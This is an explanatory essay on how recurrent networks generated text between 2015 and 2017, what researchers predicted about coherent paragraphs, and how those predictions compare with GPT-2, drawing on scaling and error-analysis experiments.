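# Predictions of coherent machine-written prose, 2015–2017, compared with what GPT-2 produced

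## How recurrent networks wrote text, and how the predictions are judged

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. To write, it picks a next piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most language models used in text demonstrations from 2015 to 2017 were recurrent neural networks, which read text one piece at a time and carry a running record of it forward. Their output had commas in the right places but rarely made sense for longer than a sentence. In February 2019, OpenAI showed GPT-2, a model of a different design that could often write a coherent paragraph. In the years between, researchers, writers and forecasters formed views on when machines would write coherently and what it would take. How good those views were depends partly on how the older networks worked and why they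 failed.

### Predicting the next character

In the blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) released free code (char-rnn) for training such networks on any text file and explained the procedure with a toy example. The alphabet has four letters, h, e, l and o, and the only training text is the word "hello". The network reads "h" and produces a score for each letter that might follow: 1.0 for h, 2.2 for e, −3.0 for l and 4.1 for o. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all four exponentials. This gives "o" a probability of about 84 percent and the right answer, "e", about 13 percent. Training then slightly changes every parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to raise the score of "e" and lower the others. With a real text, this step is repeated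 many times.

In "hello", the first "l" is followed by another "l", and the second is followed by "o". A network predicting the next letter receives the same input both times, so it can only get both right if it has some record of the earlier letters.

To generate text, the program draws a character at random according to the probabilities, feeds it back in as the next input, and draws again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favor likely characters. With the temperature near zero, Karpathy's network, trained on essays about startup companies, repeated one clause about "the same thing that was a startup" until the sample stopped.

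A recurrent network receives different input in training than when it writes, and the difference matters for long passages. During training, it always receives the correct preceding text, a practice that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call teacher forcing in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. When it writes, it receives its own output, including any mistakes. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2013) pointed out that a network with a short memory bases each prediction on a few recent inputs that it generated itself, so it has little chance to recover from an error, and he proposed a better memory as the remedy.

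### Why distant words were hard to use

The running record is a list of numbers, the state. In the simplest recurrent network each new state comes from the old state and the current input:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hh}\,h_{t-1} + W_{xh}\,x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current character, $h_{t-1}$ the old state and $h_t$ the new one. The two $W$s are tables of learned weights, the same at every step, and the tanh function squashes each result to between −1 and 1. The network computes its next prediction from the new state. Jurafsky and Martin note that the state can, in principle, hold information from the first word of a text. In practice, the limited room in the state and the way training works made this difficult.

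The state has the same size after ten characters as after ten thousand. Machine translation gave early evidence that this fixed size hurts performance. The usual translation network of 2014 read a whole English sentence into a single list of numbers and wrote the French from that list alone. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the list was a bottleneck, and found that translation quality dropped steeply as sentences got longer. One test sentence defined a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital. The French was correct up to "medical centre" but then strayed from the English, ending with somebody's state of health instead of the doctor's status as a health care worker. Their alternative, called attention, kept a separate list for every English word and let the network weigh those lists afresh for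 each French word it wrote. It raised the score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8 for networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

It is also hard to train a recurrent network to connect distant words. For a network to learn that a word in one sentence matters three sentences later, training has to pass a correction backwards through every step in between, and each step multiplies the correction by some factor. A factor of 0.9 would leave about 0.003 percent of the correction after 100 steps, while a factor of 1.1 would multiply it almost 14,000-fold. Thomas (2025) writes in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* that a five-layer network reading 1,024 characters behaves in training like a network of 5,120 layers.

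Practitioners therefore cut the text into short stretches and passed corrections back only within each one. Karpathy used 100 characters, which is about 18 words at the average of 5.6 characters a word that Graves gives for a standard set of newspaper articles. The average sentence in those articles is slightly longer. The network's state still carried over from one stretch to the next. Graves let it run through 100 stretches, or 10,000 characters, so old information could survive, but the corrections could not reach back far enough to train the network directly to keep it. It is unclear how much harm the cut did. Karpathy found that halving the stretch to 50 characters made almost no difference, and Thomas's explanation is that the corrections would mostly have faded by then anyway.

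Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is the variant that nearly everyone used for text. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) designed it against fading corrections. It adds a second list of numbers, the cell, with gates that control access to it. In the version that Graves used, the central line is

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t \tanh(\dots)$$

where $c_t$ is the cell, the bracket holds a mix of the current input and the previous state, and the gates $f_t$ (forget) and $i_t$ (input) lie between 0 and 1. With the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0, a value passes from step to step almost unchanged, and so does the correction travelling the other way. The network computes the gate settings itself at every step, from weights that training adjusts. Karpathy found one cell that had become a detector for quotation marks: it switched on inside a quotation and off at the end. On artificial tasks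 the original *Long Short-Term Memory* paper reported links across more than 1,000 steps.

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) tested how trained word-level LSTMs used context in ordinary prose by altering the preceding text and checking when predictions got worse. Removing everything more than about 200 words back barely mattered. Within those 200 words, shuffling a sentence-length window hurt predictions only if the window covered roughly the latest 20 words, and shuffling or reversing everything beyond the latest 50 had no effect. Replacing the distant words with random text did hurt. So the networks still used which distant words had occurred but not their order, which preserved a rough topic but lost who did what to whom.

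Khandelwal and colleagues also varied the size of the network and the length of the training stretch, one at a time. Each change affected overall accuracy but not how far back the network used context, which is some evidence about whether size alone would have helped. Their two training sets had only 0.9 million and 2.1 million words, however, so the result leaves open what an LSTM would do with a thousand times more text.

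GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that keeps no running state. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for translation, using attention and no recurrence. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token (the unit of text a model works with, such as a character or a word). At each position it compares a "query" computed from the current token with a "key" computed from each token it may use, turns the matches into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of values computed from those tokens. It can therefore use a word 500 tokens back in one step, whereas a recurrent network has to carry information about that word through 500 updates. However, long texts need much more computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and models such as GPT-2 have a fixed maximum length. In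 training, a transformer can process all positions of a text at once, while a recurrent network has to finish each step before it starts the next. This made it easier to train on more text, which is one reason why it is so hard to separate the effects of design and scale.

### Four levels of coherence

"Coherent" covers several abilities, and the recurrent networks had some of them. It helps to keep four levels apart:

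1. Spelling and grammar. The words exist and stand in an order that English allows.
2. Sense within a sentence. The sentence means something.
3. Tracking people and things across sentences. "She" or "the company" picks out someone or something already mentioned, and what the text has established about them stays true.
4. One subject over a paragraph or page. Each sentence adds something to the same matter.

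The tracking level is easy to overlook because readers do the tracking without noticing. In a short example from Hockenmaier's university course slides, *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, John goes to Einstein's for lunch, the cafe is closed, and this makes him angry. Readers have to infer that the cafe is Einstein's. A coherent paragraph needs all four levels, and the networks of 2015 fell short mostly at the upper ones.

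The networks also learned these levels roughly in that order. Karpathy printed samples from a network at intervals while it trained on *War and Peace*. After 100 rounds it produced jumbled letters with spaces between them. After 500 it could spell "we" and "his", and by about 2,000 it was producing names, quotation marks and mostly real words. Themes running over several words emerged much later.

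Karpathy's imitation of Paul Graham, an investor known for essays on startups, best shows how recurrent networks wrote at the time. Karpathy trained an LSTM with two layers and about 3.5 million parameters on roughly one megabyte of Graham's essays, which he called a very small dataset. The excerpt begins, "The surprised in investors weren't going to raise money."

Every word in the excerpt is real and the apostrophes are in place, which is impressive for a program that started without any words. The grammar holds for a few words at a time, but "the surprised" lacks a noun. The individual sentences mostly make no sense. In the later phrase "a bad successful startup", for example, each word fits the one next to it, but the phrase contradicts itself. No subject carries over from one sentence to the next, and investors, programmers, an acquirer, founders, users and kids are each mentioned once.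 At one point the acquirer "could see them", but "them" doesn't clearly refer to any earlier noun.

The excerpt stays on startups throughout, but this makes it look more coherent than it is, because nearly all of the network's training text was about startups. Graves's network is a fairer test because it trained on Wikipedia, where the subject changes with every article. Its sample keeps returning to missiles, which Graves traced to the last complete article in the training text, about intercontinental ballistic missiles. The sample kept using the vocabulary of missiles, but no statement about them led to the next. Graves judged that the text made no sense beyond short phrases.

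Karpathy's other samples also lose track of earlier text, and the errors are easy to check. A network trained on a mathematics textbook began a proof but ended it as a lemma. Another, trained on the Linux source code, used variables it had never declared. Karpathy attributed such errors to the distance between the two parts of the text that had to match, and said that larger and better models made fewer of the mathematical ones.

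Singh (2024) notes in the course slides *Natural Language Processing* that people tend to force a coherent reading onto text that lacks one. A commenter under Karpathy's post had trained a larger network on 400 megabytes of research grant abstracts and found the results almost reasonable, as if the reader just didn't know the technical terms well enough. In the example the commenter posted, a grant in chemical oceanography has a title about electoral research, and its expiry date, February 1992, is earlier than its start date, September 1992.

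### Scoring a prediction

The predicted event is a machine writing a coherent paragraph, meaning several sentences that keep to one subject, keep track of people and things, and do not contradict each other. We compare the predicted timing with February 2019, when OpenAI showed GPT-2, and grade each prediction on both its timing and the cause proposed.

The score for timing depends on whether the person gave a date or a horizon, and whether it held. The score for cause depends on whether the person expected scale, a new architecture, more data, or nothing in particular to make the difference. More data is strictly a part of scale, but it is listed separately where someone named it alone. GPT-2's release cannot settle the score for cause, because GPT-2 differed from the networks of 2015 in design, size and training text all at once. Settling it requires experiments that change one of these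 and hold the others constant. A remark that names neither a time nor a cause is treated as an attitude and gets no score, however confident it sounds.

Karpathy wrote that the Paul Graham network would not replace Graham "anytime soon". That phrase is too vague to be clearly right or wrong, so the prediction counts as neither a hit nor a miss. GPT-2 came three years and nine months later, and replacing a well-known essayist is in any case harder than writing one coherent paragraph. Graves, writing in 2013, a little before the period, gave no date, so he is scored only on what he said would help or limit the text. He thought a larger network or more data could perhaps make it more realistic, but added that it seemed "futile" to expect meaningful language from a machine with no experience of the world that language refers to. This second claim describes an obstacle that scale would not remove.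 It is harder to score, because people can agree that a paragraph is coherent by the definition above and still disagree about whether the machine means anything by it.

People copy bold forecasts and funny samples for years, but hardly anyone records a colleague's lukewarm guess. Karpathy, for example, picked excerpts he found fun for his post, which went viral and, according to Thomas, fed a long-running joke about bots forced to watch thousands of hours of television. Famous quotations, whether right or wrong, are therefore weak evidence of what a typical researcher expected. A survey in which everyone answers the same question is better evidence, and researchers took one in 2016.

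## What builders said would make the text coherent, 2015–2017

People who built neural networks for text often said what would improve the writing but seldom predicted when it would improve. Most named larger networks or attention. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who worked at Google, gave a number of years for two forecasts, but one was about describing videos and the other about common sense.

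### Larger networks

The idea that size might be enough is older than 2015. In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011) trained a character-by-character network with 4.9 million parameters for five days on eight graphics processors. They believed it was the largest use of a recurrent network up to then. The most intriguing of almost ten attempts to continue "The meaning of life is" began with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction", then mentioned a good boy, a show's agreement and the 15th century. They ended the paper by saying that "brute force alone" might be enough to reach a higher standard of performance if they could train much bigger networks, with "millions of units and billions of connections".

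In this remark, Sutskever and his co-authors named scale as the cause but gave no date. A connection corresponds roughly to a parameter, so they were imagining a network hundreds of times larger than theirs. GPT-2, which came from a company Sutskever co-founded, had 1.5 billion parameters, about 300 times as many as their network. It was about the size they had imagined, but their remark was about recurrent networks, and GPT-2 was not recurrent. By "performance," they meant accuracy in predicting the next character, not coherence.

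A network can improve its predictions for a while by learning grammar and shallow associations, such as that "milk" often comes soon after "cow". Sutskever and colleagues argued in the paper that, past some point, the network can predict better only by understanding more of what the text means. If that is right, and if brute force keeps improving the predictions, it should eventually produce text that makes sense.

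Their measurements, though, showed only small gains from adding text alone. They measured the network's uncertainty in bits per character, where 1.6 bits is about the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely characters. Roughly ten times more Wikipedia text lowered the figure from 1.60 to 1.55, and ten times more newspaper text lowered it from 1.48 to 1.47. With the larger Wikipedia set, the network scored almost the same on text it had trained on (1.54) as on new text, which suggests that the network itself was now limiting the score.

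That fits the hope for a better design just as well as the hope for a bigger network. Sutskever and colleagues had changed the design so that each incoming character selects the weights that update the state. On machine learning papers, a small version of this network scored 1.56, against 1.65 for a standard recurrent network with slightly more parameters.

Four years later, Karpathy reported fewer mathematical slips with "larger/better models", a phrase that doesn't separate size from design. His practical advice leaned towards size. He told a commenter who had gigabytes of guitar music written out as text to use three layers, make the state as big as would fit, and train for a long time. His own networks for Linux code had about 10 million parameters, as many as his graphics card could hold, and he placed them at the lower end for recurrent networks.

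He also explained why enlarging the state sharply increases the computation. The table $W_{hh}$, which helps turn the old state into the new one, has a row and a column for every number in the state. A state of 512 numbers therefore needs about 262,000 weights and a state of 1,024 about 1.05 million, so doubling the state quadruples this part of the computation at every step. Karpathy wanted a network with a huge memory, containing all of Wikipedia for example, and a fixed amount of computation per step, which was not possible with a plain recurrent network of any size.

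Other builders listed scale and design side by side. In *Deep Learning*, a set of conference tutorial slides, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun (2015) gave four ingredients for progress towards AI: lots of data, very flexible models, enough computing power and "powerful priors". Priors are assumptions built into a network so it can handle far more combinations than any training set contains. The three researchers proposed building in compositionality, the way language makes new meanings out of known parts. The list doesn't rank scale (data and computing power) against design (priors), so it isn't a prediction that either would be decisive.

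### What the Shakespeare samples proved

Expectations for larger networks depended partly on how much the small ones had already learned. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, thought most readers of Karpathy's post were impressed for the wrong reasons. Two days after the post, he used about 30 lines of code and no neural network to imitate Shakespeare in *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*.

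Goldberg's program counts which character follows each run of *n* letters in Shakespeare's works and turns the counts into proportions. After "ello", for example, the next character is "w" 82 percent of the time. The program generates text by drawing each new character from the proportions for the last *n* letters. When *n* was 2, the output was gibberish. Goldberg found it quite reasonable at 4, and at 7 or 10, which is one or two words, he judged it on a par with Karpathy's samples.

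A program that uses only ten letters of context can't keep track of who is speaking or what about. If it imitates Shakespeare as well as the network does, the network's imitation is no evidence that the network could keep track of these things. Drama is also an easy test, because the speaker changes every few lines and readers hardly expect one speech to follow from the last.

In Karpathy's samples of generated Linux code, the indentation was right, and brackets and comments that opened also closed. Goldberg's counting program did worse on Linux code. It produced junk when it predicted from the previous 10 letters, and even 20 letters were far too few to keep the brackets and indentation in order. Goldberg could have programmed it to track open brackets, but he was impressed that the LSTM seemed to have learned to do this by itself, provided that Karpathy had not picked unusually good samples.

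Counting longer runs of letters would not have fixed the simple method. Sutskever and colleagues had pointed out that a long passage almost never occurs twice, so a program that depends on exact matches soon runs out of matches to count. Their network could balance brackets and quotation marks about 30 characters apart, which a counting program could do only by storing runs of 31 characters.

Goldberg made no forecast, so he gets no score. But his reply leaves little support for any prediction of coherent paragraphs based on the Shakespeare samples. The brackets were better evidence, but an open bracket is about the simplest thing a writer can keep track of. A paragraph about three people requires keeping track of many more facts, which change as the text goes on.

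### Reminding the network of its subject

Zachary Lipton, a doctoral student in San Diego, worked on keeping generated text on its subject. In December 2015, he wrote in *Deep Learning Transcends the Bag of Words* that character-level networks learn to form words, sentences and even paragraphs without treating each separately. The usual way to tell a network what to write about was to put the subject into its first state. Lipton saw a weakness in this method, because the network then had to retain that information until the last character.

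Lipton and two colleagues used data from a beer website with more than 1.5 million reviews. They instead gave their network the star rating and the type of beer at every step, along with the previous character. The network could then write reviews hundreds of characters long that matched both the rating and the beer throughout.

One of the results, a one-star review of a lager, covers the color, smell, taste and finish in a sensible order. It is negative almost throughout, and calls the lager "probably the worst beer I've ever had". But just before that, it calls the beer "a tad better" without making clear than what, and it ends by saying the beer was perhaps "a little better in the bottle". The reminders kept the review on its subject but didn't stop it from contradicting itself. They also work only for facts supplied in advance, and most of what a writer has to remember comes up during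 the writing. Lipton expected that related models could "eventually" help to build dialogue systems, but gave no date.

### Attention, with the recurrence kept

With attention, a network can fetch such reminders from earlier text. Karpathy called attention "the most interesting recent architectural innovation in neural networks". His first example was DeepMind's Neural Turing Machine, a recurrent network with a separate bank of memory. The network reads the bank by attention, and the bank can grow without the state growing too, which partly provides the large memory Karpathy wanted.

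In *Understanding LSTM Networks* (August 2015), Chris Olah asked whether there would be another step as big as the LSTM, and reported "a common opinion among researchers" that there would and that it was attention. Olah worked at Google and thanked several well-known researchers there, including Sutskever, for feedback on the post. He didn't say how many people held the opinion, but his remark is the best sign that it was widespread.

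The posts only partly predicted the transformer, because Olah and Karpathy both pictured attention inside a recurrent neural network (RNN). Rami, in *Sutskever 30*, a later reader's notes on both posts, goes further and finds that Olah's already mentions the revolution that was about to come. Olah described the idea as letting "every step of an RNN" pick what to look at. Karpathy discussed attention as a way to address the limitations of RNNs, and ended by predicting that these networks would "become a pervasive and critical component to intelligent systems". He was confident that an RNN would decide where to look even in complex tasks with images. WildML's *Attention and Memory in Deep Learning and NLP*, a tutorial from the period, likewise describes attention as having recently made its way into RNNs.

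The clearest case is *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, September 2016), which described four extensions that let recurrent networks use an external memory, focus on parts of an input, vary the amount of computation per step, or call functions as a computer program does. Olah and Carter noticed that all four relied on attention, and guessed that "augmented RNNs" would be important in extending what deep learning could do "over the coming years".

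Olah and Carter came close to the transformer, which appeared the following year, by singling out attention as the common element, but they still attached it to a recurrent network. Those who named attention were right that it should be added, but they did not foresee that researchers would remove recurrence. How much this matters depends on whether transformers owe their success to attention itself or to the faster training that removing recurrence allowed. The phrase "the coming years" is too vague to score for timing.

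Builders may have kept the recurrence partly because it seemed to work. Olah gave the example of a text that mentions growing up in France and later needs the word "French". He wrote that LSTMs had no trouble with such links and that remembering for long periods was practically their default behavior. He suggested that the cell might store the gender of the current subject so that the network could choose the right pronoun. Someone who trusted the LSTM's memory would naturally see attention as a useful extra. Three years later, Khandelwal and colleagues found that LSTMs lost the order of words beyond the most recent 50.

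Attention had also succeeded mostly when applied to something other than the network's own writing, such as a foreign sentence, a sound recording or an image. Writing a coherent paragraph requires referring back to the text just written. The closest example in Olah and Carter is a conversational model that focuses on earlier parts of the conversation as it composes a reply.

Karpathy, and later Olah and Carter, worried about how much computation attention required. The usual form, soft attention, gives some weight to every item in memory, so the computation grows with the size of the memory. Karpathy found "hard" attention, which picks one item and ignores the rest, more appealing and more efficient. But an all-or-nothing choice doesn't allow the small, smooth adjustments that ordinary training relies on, so researchers had to use trial-and-error methods from reinforcement learning. Olah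 and Carter thought soft attention was much more convenient because it avoided this problem, but they hoped for a version that used only part of the memory. The transformer kept soft attention despite the computation it required, so Karpathy's preference was a poor guide to this detail of its design.

Models that predicted whole words were ahead of models that predicted characters, and Karpathy also thought this was "surely a temporary thing". Sutskever and colleagues had argued in 2011 that a powerful network can easily learn which characters make up words, so the convenience of characters might be worth the extra work. Lipton added that a word-level model has no elegant way to handle misspellings and new words, and that one translation model needed four graphics processors for its 60,000 output words alone. GPT-2 predicts pieces of words, so whole words did lose their lead, but not to single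 characters.

### Forecasts with a number of years

Answering questions from the public on Reddit in November 2014, Hinton said the most exciting areas over the next five years would be "really understanding text and videos" (quoted in Manning 2015, *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*). He said he would be disappointed if by then nothing could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened".

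Hinton's five years ended in November 2019, nine months after GPT-2's release. A story needs several connected sentences, so he was in effect hoping for coherent text by that date, and his timing for that part was good. But GPT-2 could not watch a video, so it didn't fulfill the whole forecast. Hinton also said only that he would be disappointed if this didn't happen, which is weaker than predicting that it would.

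In the same session, Hinton explained what had made him optimistic about machine reasoning, rather than writing. KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014) reports that he was impressed by the Neural Turing Machine, which had learned a way to sort. For the first time, he believed that deep learning would manage "real reasoning in the not too distant future". He also thought that answering questions about pictures was a better Turing test than text alone, because people read meaning into the answers of programs that shuffle symbols without understanding them.

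On the same day as Karpathy's post, the Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015) reported his other forecast with a time frame, that computers would have common sense within a decade. According to Android Authority (2015), which summarized the interview, they would gain it through "thought vectors", lists of numbers that each encode a thought. The article also said Google was close to developing algorithms capable of natural conversation.

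Chatbots that converse naturally were in everyday use well before the forecast's ten years ended in May 2025, but common sense is much harder to date. Neither is the same as writing a coherent paragraph. The proposed cause, packing a thought into one list of numbers, fared less well as an explanation of GPT-2. Bahdanau and colleagues had already identified a similar single list as a likely bottleneck in translation, and transformers avoid it.

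Hinton's emphasis had changed again by January 2017, when he said in the interview *Four Questions For* (2017) that progress might well involve "new types of temporary memory". He didn't say what form the memory would take, but a transformer's lists for earlier tokens arguably fit that description. He also suspected that learning from small amounts of data would require radical changes to artificial neurons. GPT-2 avoided that problem by training on a very large amount of text. Between 2011 and 2017, Hinton endorsed brute force, external memory, thought vectors and new neurons, each for a somewhat different goal, so quoting only one of these can make him look either prescient or mistaken.

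In June 2015, Manning reports, Yann LeCun, who directed Facebook's AI laboratory, called language understanding the next big step for deep learning and said it should cover "entire sentences and paragraphs". He set no date and was talking about reading, though a machine that could follow a paragraph would have much of what it needs to write one.

Linguists had reasons to doubt such optimism. *Never thought I would say this* (2015), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, answered Hinton's forecasts by complaining that the field had been "five years away from this sort of stuff for a very long time". Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, was friendlier to neural networks but noted that their gains in language were more modest than in speech and vision, and thought this could easily remain so. He hoped researchers would work on how networks build the meaning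 of a sentence from its parts, and saw linguists as the people to design such systems.

Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher, raised the most specific doubt about how progress would come in a question session in September 2014. He was not convinced that the way forward in language was to combine "huge amounts of data with black-box learning architectures". Manning quoted this and disagreed, despite his own interest in linguistic structure. GPT-2 was very close to the combination Jordan doubted. It was a general-purpose network trained on a great deal of text, with no grammar built in.

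## Experiments before GPT-2 that tested size against design

Jordan doubted that huge amounts of data and a general-purpose network were the way forward in language, while Sutskever and colleagues thought brute force might be enough. One way to test such views is to make a network larger and check which mistakes disappear. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei did this using the text of *War and Peace* in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), a few weeks after Karpathy's blog post. They found that extra size mostly fixed mistakes that depended on the last few letters, and suspected that the rest might need new designs. By the end of 2017, three much larger experiments had made size look more promising, though none measured whether a paragraph was coherent.

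### Sorting the errors on *War and Peace*

Karpathy and colleagues trained three kinds of recurrent network: the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit (a simpler relative of the LSTM), and the plain recurrent network, the simplest of the three. They trained each kind in up to four sizes, from about 50,000 to 1.3 million parameters, with nearly equal parameter counts within each size.

Both size and design helped. The smallest two-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 4.2 per character, equivalent to a choice among 4.2 equally likely characters, and the largest had a perplexity of 3.0. A two-layer LSTM with about 130,000 parameters also predicted slightly better than the best of the simplest networks with about 400,000, so on this novel the better design helped about as much as tripling the size.

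Karpathy and colleagues then examined the individual mistakes. They counted a character as an error if the network had given it a probability below one half. The best LSTM, which had three layers, made 140,000 errors on about 330,000 characters of the novel that it had not trained on, or 42 percent. To sort these errors, they used a series of idealized "oracles", each of which corrects one kind of error perfectly. They removed the errors that the first oracle could correct, applied the second to the rest, and so on.

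| Kind of error, in the order removed | What the oracle corrected | Share of the best LSTM's errors | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Characters that a counting program could predict from at most the last nine | 18% (about 25,000) | Larger networks |
| Memory | Letters after the first in words that had appeared recently | 6% (about 8,000) | Letting the network attend to recent text |
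| Rare words | Words that the training text contained only a few times, or never | 9% (about 13,000) | More training text |
| Word starts | Characters after a space, quotation mark or new line | 37% (about 52,000) | Training over longer stretches, or networks that work on several time scales |
| Punctuation and unexplained | Everything else | 30% (about 42,000) | None |

The memory errors are the closest to a failure of coherence. Karpathy and colleagues gave the example "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him." If the network failed to predict letters in the first "Mary", it almost always failed on the same letters in the second, only two words later. Their preferred remedy was something like a Memory Network, which can attend to recent text while making its next prediction. A transformer does something similar, so this was a good guess about design, although it addressed only 6 percent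 of the errors.

To test the effect of size, they ran the same analysis on their best LSTM with about 50,000 parameters. It made 184,000 errors, 44,000 more than the larger model. Of these additional errors, 36,000 were local, 5,000 were unexplained, and 3,000 were spread over the other kinds.

These figures imply that the small network made about 61,000 local errors, compared with about 25,000 for the large one. The large network, with 26 times as many parameters, therefore made about 59 percent fewer local errors. All other errors fell by less than 7 percent, from about 123,000 to about 115,000. Karpathy and colleagues took this as "some evidence" that researchers might need to improve the architecture "instead of simply scaling up the basic model".

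Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei also wrote in their conclusion that scaling up "almost entirely eliminates" the local errors. This was an overstatement, since about 25,000 remained. They corrected it in the workshop version (2016), writing that larger models could significantly reduce local errors and bigger datasets could address rare words, but that the remaining errors might need new architectures.

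### Why small networks were a poor guide

The inference was reasonable for networks of this size, but the larger of the two had only 1.3 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-2. Comparing two networks this small can't show much about what happens after another thousandfold increase, particularly if different abilities improve at different sizes.

The same paper gives some evidence that they do improve in sequence. Karpathy and colleagues compared an LSTM, as it trained, with simple networks that were given only the last one, two, three or four characters. The LSTM's predictions were at first most like those of the one-character network, then those of the two-character network, and so on. Karpathy and colleagues described the LSTM as growing its competence over longer and longer distances. If larger networks also improve on short distances first, early gains should be mostly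 local, and they don't imply that later gains will be local too.

The training text was also very small. *War and Peace* has about 3.3 million characters, and the networks trained on 80 percent of it, which is less than half a million words. Both networks trained on the same text, so the experiment varied only one part of scale, the size of the network, and could not show what a larger network would do with more text. The rare-word errors, for example, were unlikely to disappear without more examples of those words.

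Many of the remaining errors may also have been unavoidable. The largest category was errors at the start of a new word, where several words often fit equally well, so even a perfect model of Tolstoy's prose would often give no single letter a probability above one half. The count of 115,000 remaining errors therefore overstates how much any new design could have achieved.

Karpathy and colleagues pointed out that the order in which they applied the oracles affected how errors were classified. They removed local errors first, so a mistake that either the last nine characters or a better memory could have fixed counted as local. This would make the gains from size look somewhat more local than they were.

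As a prediction, their inference gets a score only for cause. It named a new architecture, hedged it with "might", and gave no date.

### LAMBADA, a test of the wider passage

A network can predict letters well without keeping the people in a story consistent. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) built a test for this in *The LAMBADA dataset* because they were worried that neural networks gave an illusion of understanding. For instance, one network trained on conversations generated "lawyer" when asked about its job and "doctor" when asked what it did, answers that are plausible separately but inconsistent together.

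The task in LAMBADA is to guess the last word of a passage from a novel. In one passage, Gabriel, Heather and Flannery are talking about a craftsman. Heather praises him, Flannery agrees, and somebody adds that he was Polish. The missing word is the name of that last speaker, Gabriel. A reader who has followed the conversation can guess it easily, but not from the final sentence alone.

The passages came from unpublished novels, so that neither people nor machines could rely on having read them. Paperno and colleagues first used four simple language models to throw out easy passages. If any of the four gave the right word a probability of at least 0.00175, they dropped the passage. They then paid people to guess the words in three steps:

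1. One person read the whole passage and had to guess the word exactly.
2. A second person did the same.
3. Up to ten others saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. If any of them got the word, the passage was out.

About one passage in 25 passed all three steps, and each one kept cost $1.24 on average. The final set has 10,022 passages of about 75 words each. Nearly half of the missing words are names, and in more than 80 percent of passages the missing word also appears earlier. The test therefore mostly measures the third level of coherence, which is keeping track of people and things across sentences.

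Paperno and colleagues trained several models on 203 million words from novels. They then tested the models on LAMBADA passages and on ordinary passages, both taken from a second set of novels.

| Model | Correct on LAMBADA | Correct on ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 0.1% | 19.1% |
| Counting program that favors recent words | 0.1% | 19.1% |
| Simple recurrent network | 0% | 15.4% |
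| LSTM | 0% | 21.9% |
| Memory Network | 0% | 8.5% |
| Random capitalized word from the passage | 7.3% | 0% |

The LSTM correctly predicted the last word of ordinary passages about one time in five, so it was a competent language model. On LAMBADA, however, it did worse than a program that picked a capitalized word from the passage at random.

The zeros exaggerate a real gap between people and machines, however, because both filters used to select the passages widened it. Paperno and colleagues admitted that standard language models were "bound to fail" on the test "by design", since the first filter had removed the passages that such models found easy. The human filter then kept only passages that two people had solved.

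A less extreme measure is the rank each model gave the correct word among its 60,000 options. The LSTM's median rank was 324. The counting program whose only addition was a bonus for recent words had a median rank of 87. This fits what Karpathy and colleagues found with "Mary". An LSTM could in principle remember and reuse earlier words, but it didn't learn to do so reliably.

The Memory Network, the type of design that Karpathy and colleagues had recommended, scored zero on LAMBADA, with a median rank of 846 for the correct word. It was also the weakest of the five models on ordinary passages. These results are some evidence against the view that a new design would be enough, though Paperno and colleagues called their experiments very preliminary and said that better tuning or attention might help.

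Even so, they would have been surprised if minor changes had brought the models up to human level. They suspected that successful models would need a longer-term memory and some ability to reason about its contents. They gave no date and didn't mention larger networks as a solution. Less than three years later, GPT-2 scored 63 percent, against an estimated 86 percent for people, according to *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019).

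### A billion words, but no paragraphs

Researchers at Google had already tried much larger networks. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) trained LSTMs on about 0.8 billion words. They lowered the best single-model perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0, and averaging several models lowered perplexity further, to 23.7.

Jozefowicz and colleagues found that perplexity fell consistently as networks grew, and wrote, "Unsurprisingly, size matters." Perplexity was 54.1 with 512 units in the LSTM layer, 48.2 with 1,024, 43.7 with 2,048 and 37.9 with 8,192. The best models were the largest that fit into the memory of a graphics processor.

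Training method and network design also affected perplexity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on memorized examples, lowered the perplexity of the network with 8,192 units from 37.9 to 32.2 without adding parameters. Replacing the LSTM with a simple recurrent network of similar size made perplexity about 5 points worse. Jozefowicz and colleagues credited several components for the improvement.

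The number of parameters is also misleading here. The previous record holder had 20 billion, and the new one had about 1 billion. Enlarging the recurrent layer from 512 to 2,048 units helped, but it barely changed the total, from 0.82 to 0.83 billion, because nearly all of the parameters belonged to the tables for a vocabulary of almost 800,000 words.

The benchmark consists of single sentences in shuffled order, so a model trained on it couldn't learn how one sentence leads to the next. This was the experiment's main limitation as evidence for a forecast about paragraphs. The samples are mostly fluent news sentences, far better than anything in Karpathy's post, but like the training sentences, each is about something different. In one, a crowd gathers at "Hever Castle on Long Beach". The experiment was strong evidence that size and better training could produce good sentences, the second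 level of coherence, but it couldn't provide evidence about the higher levels.

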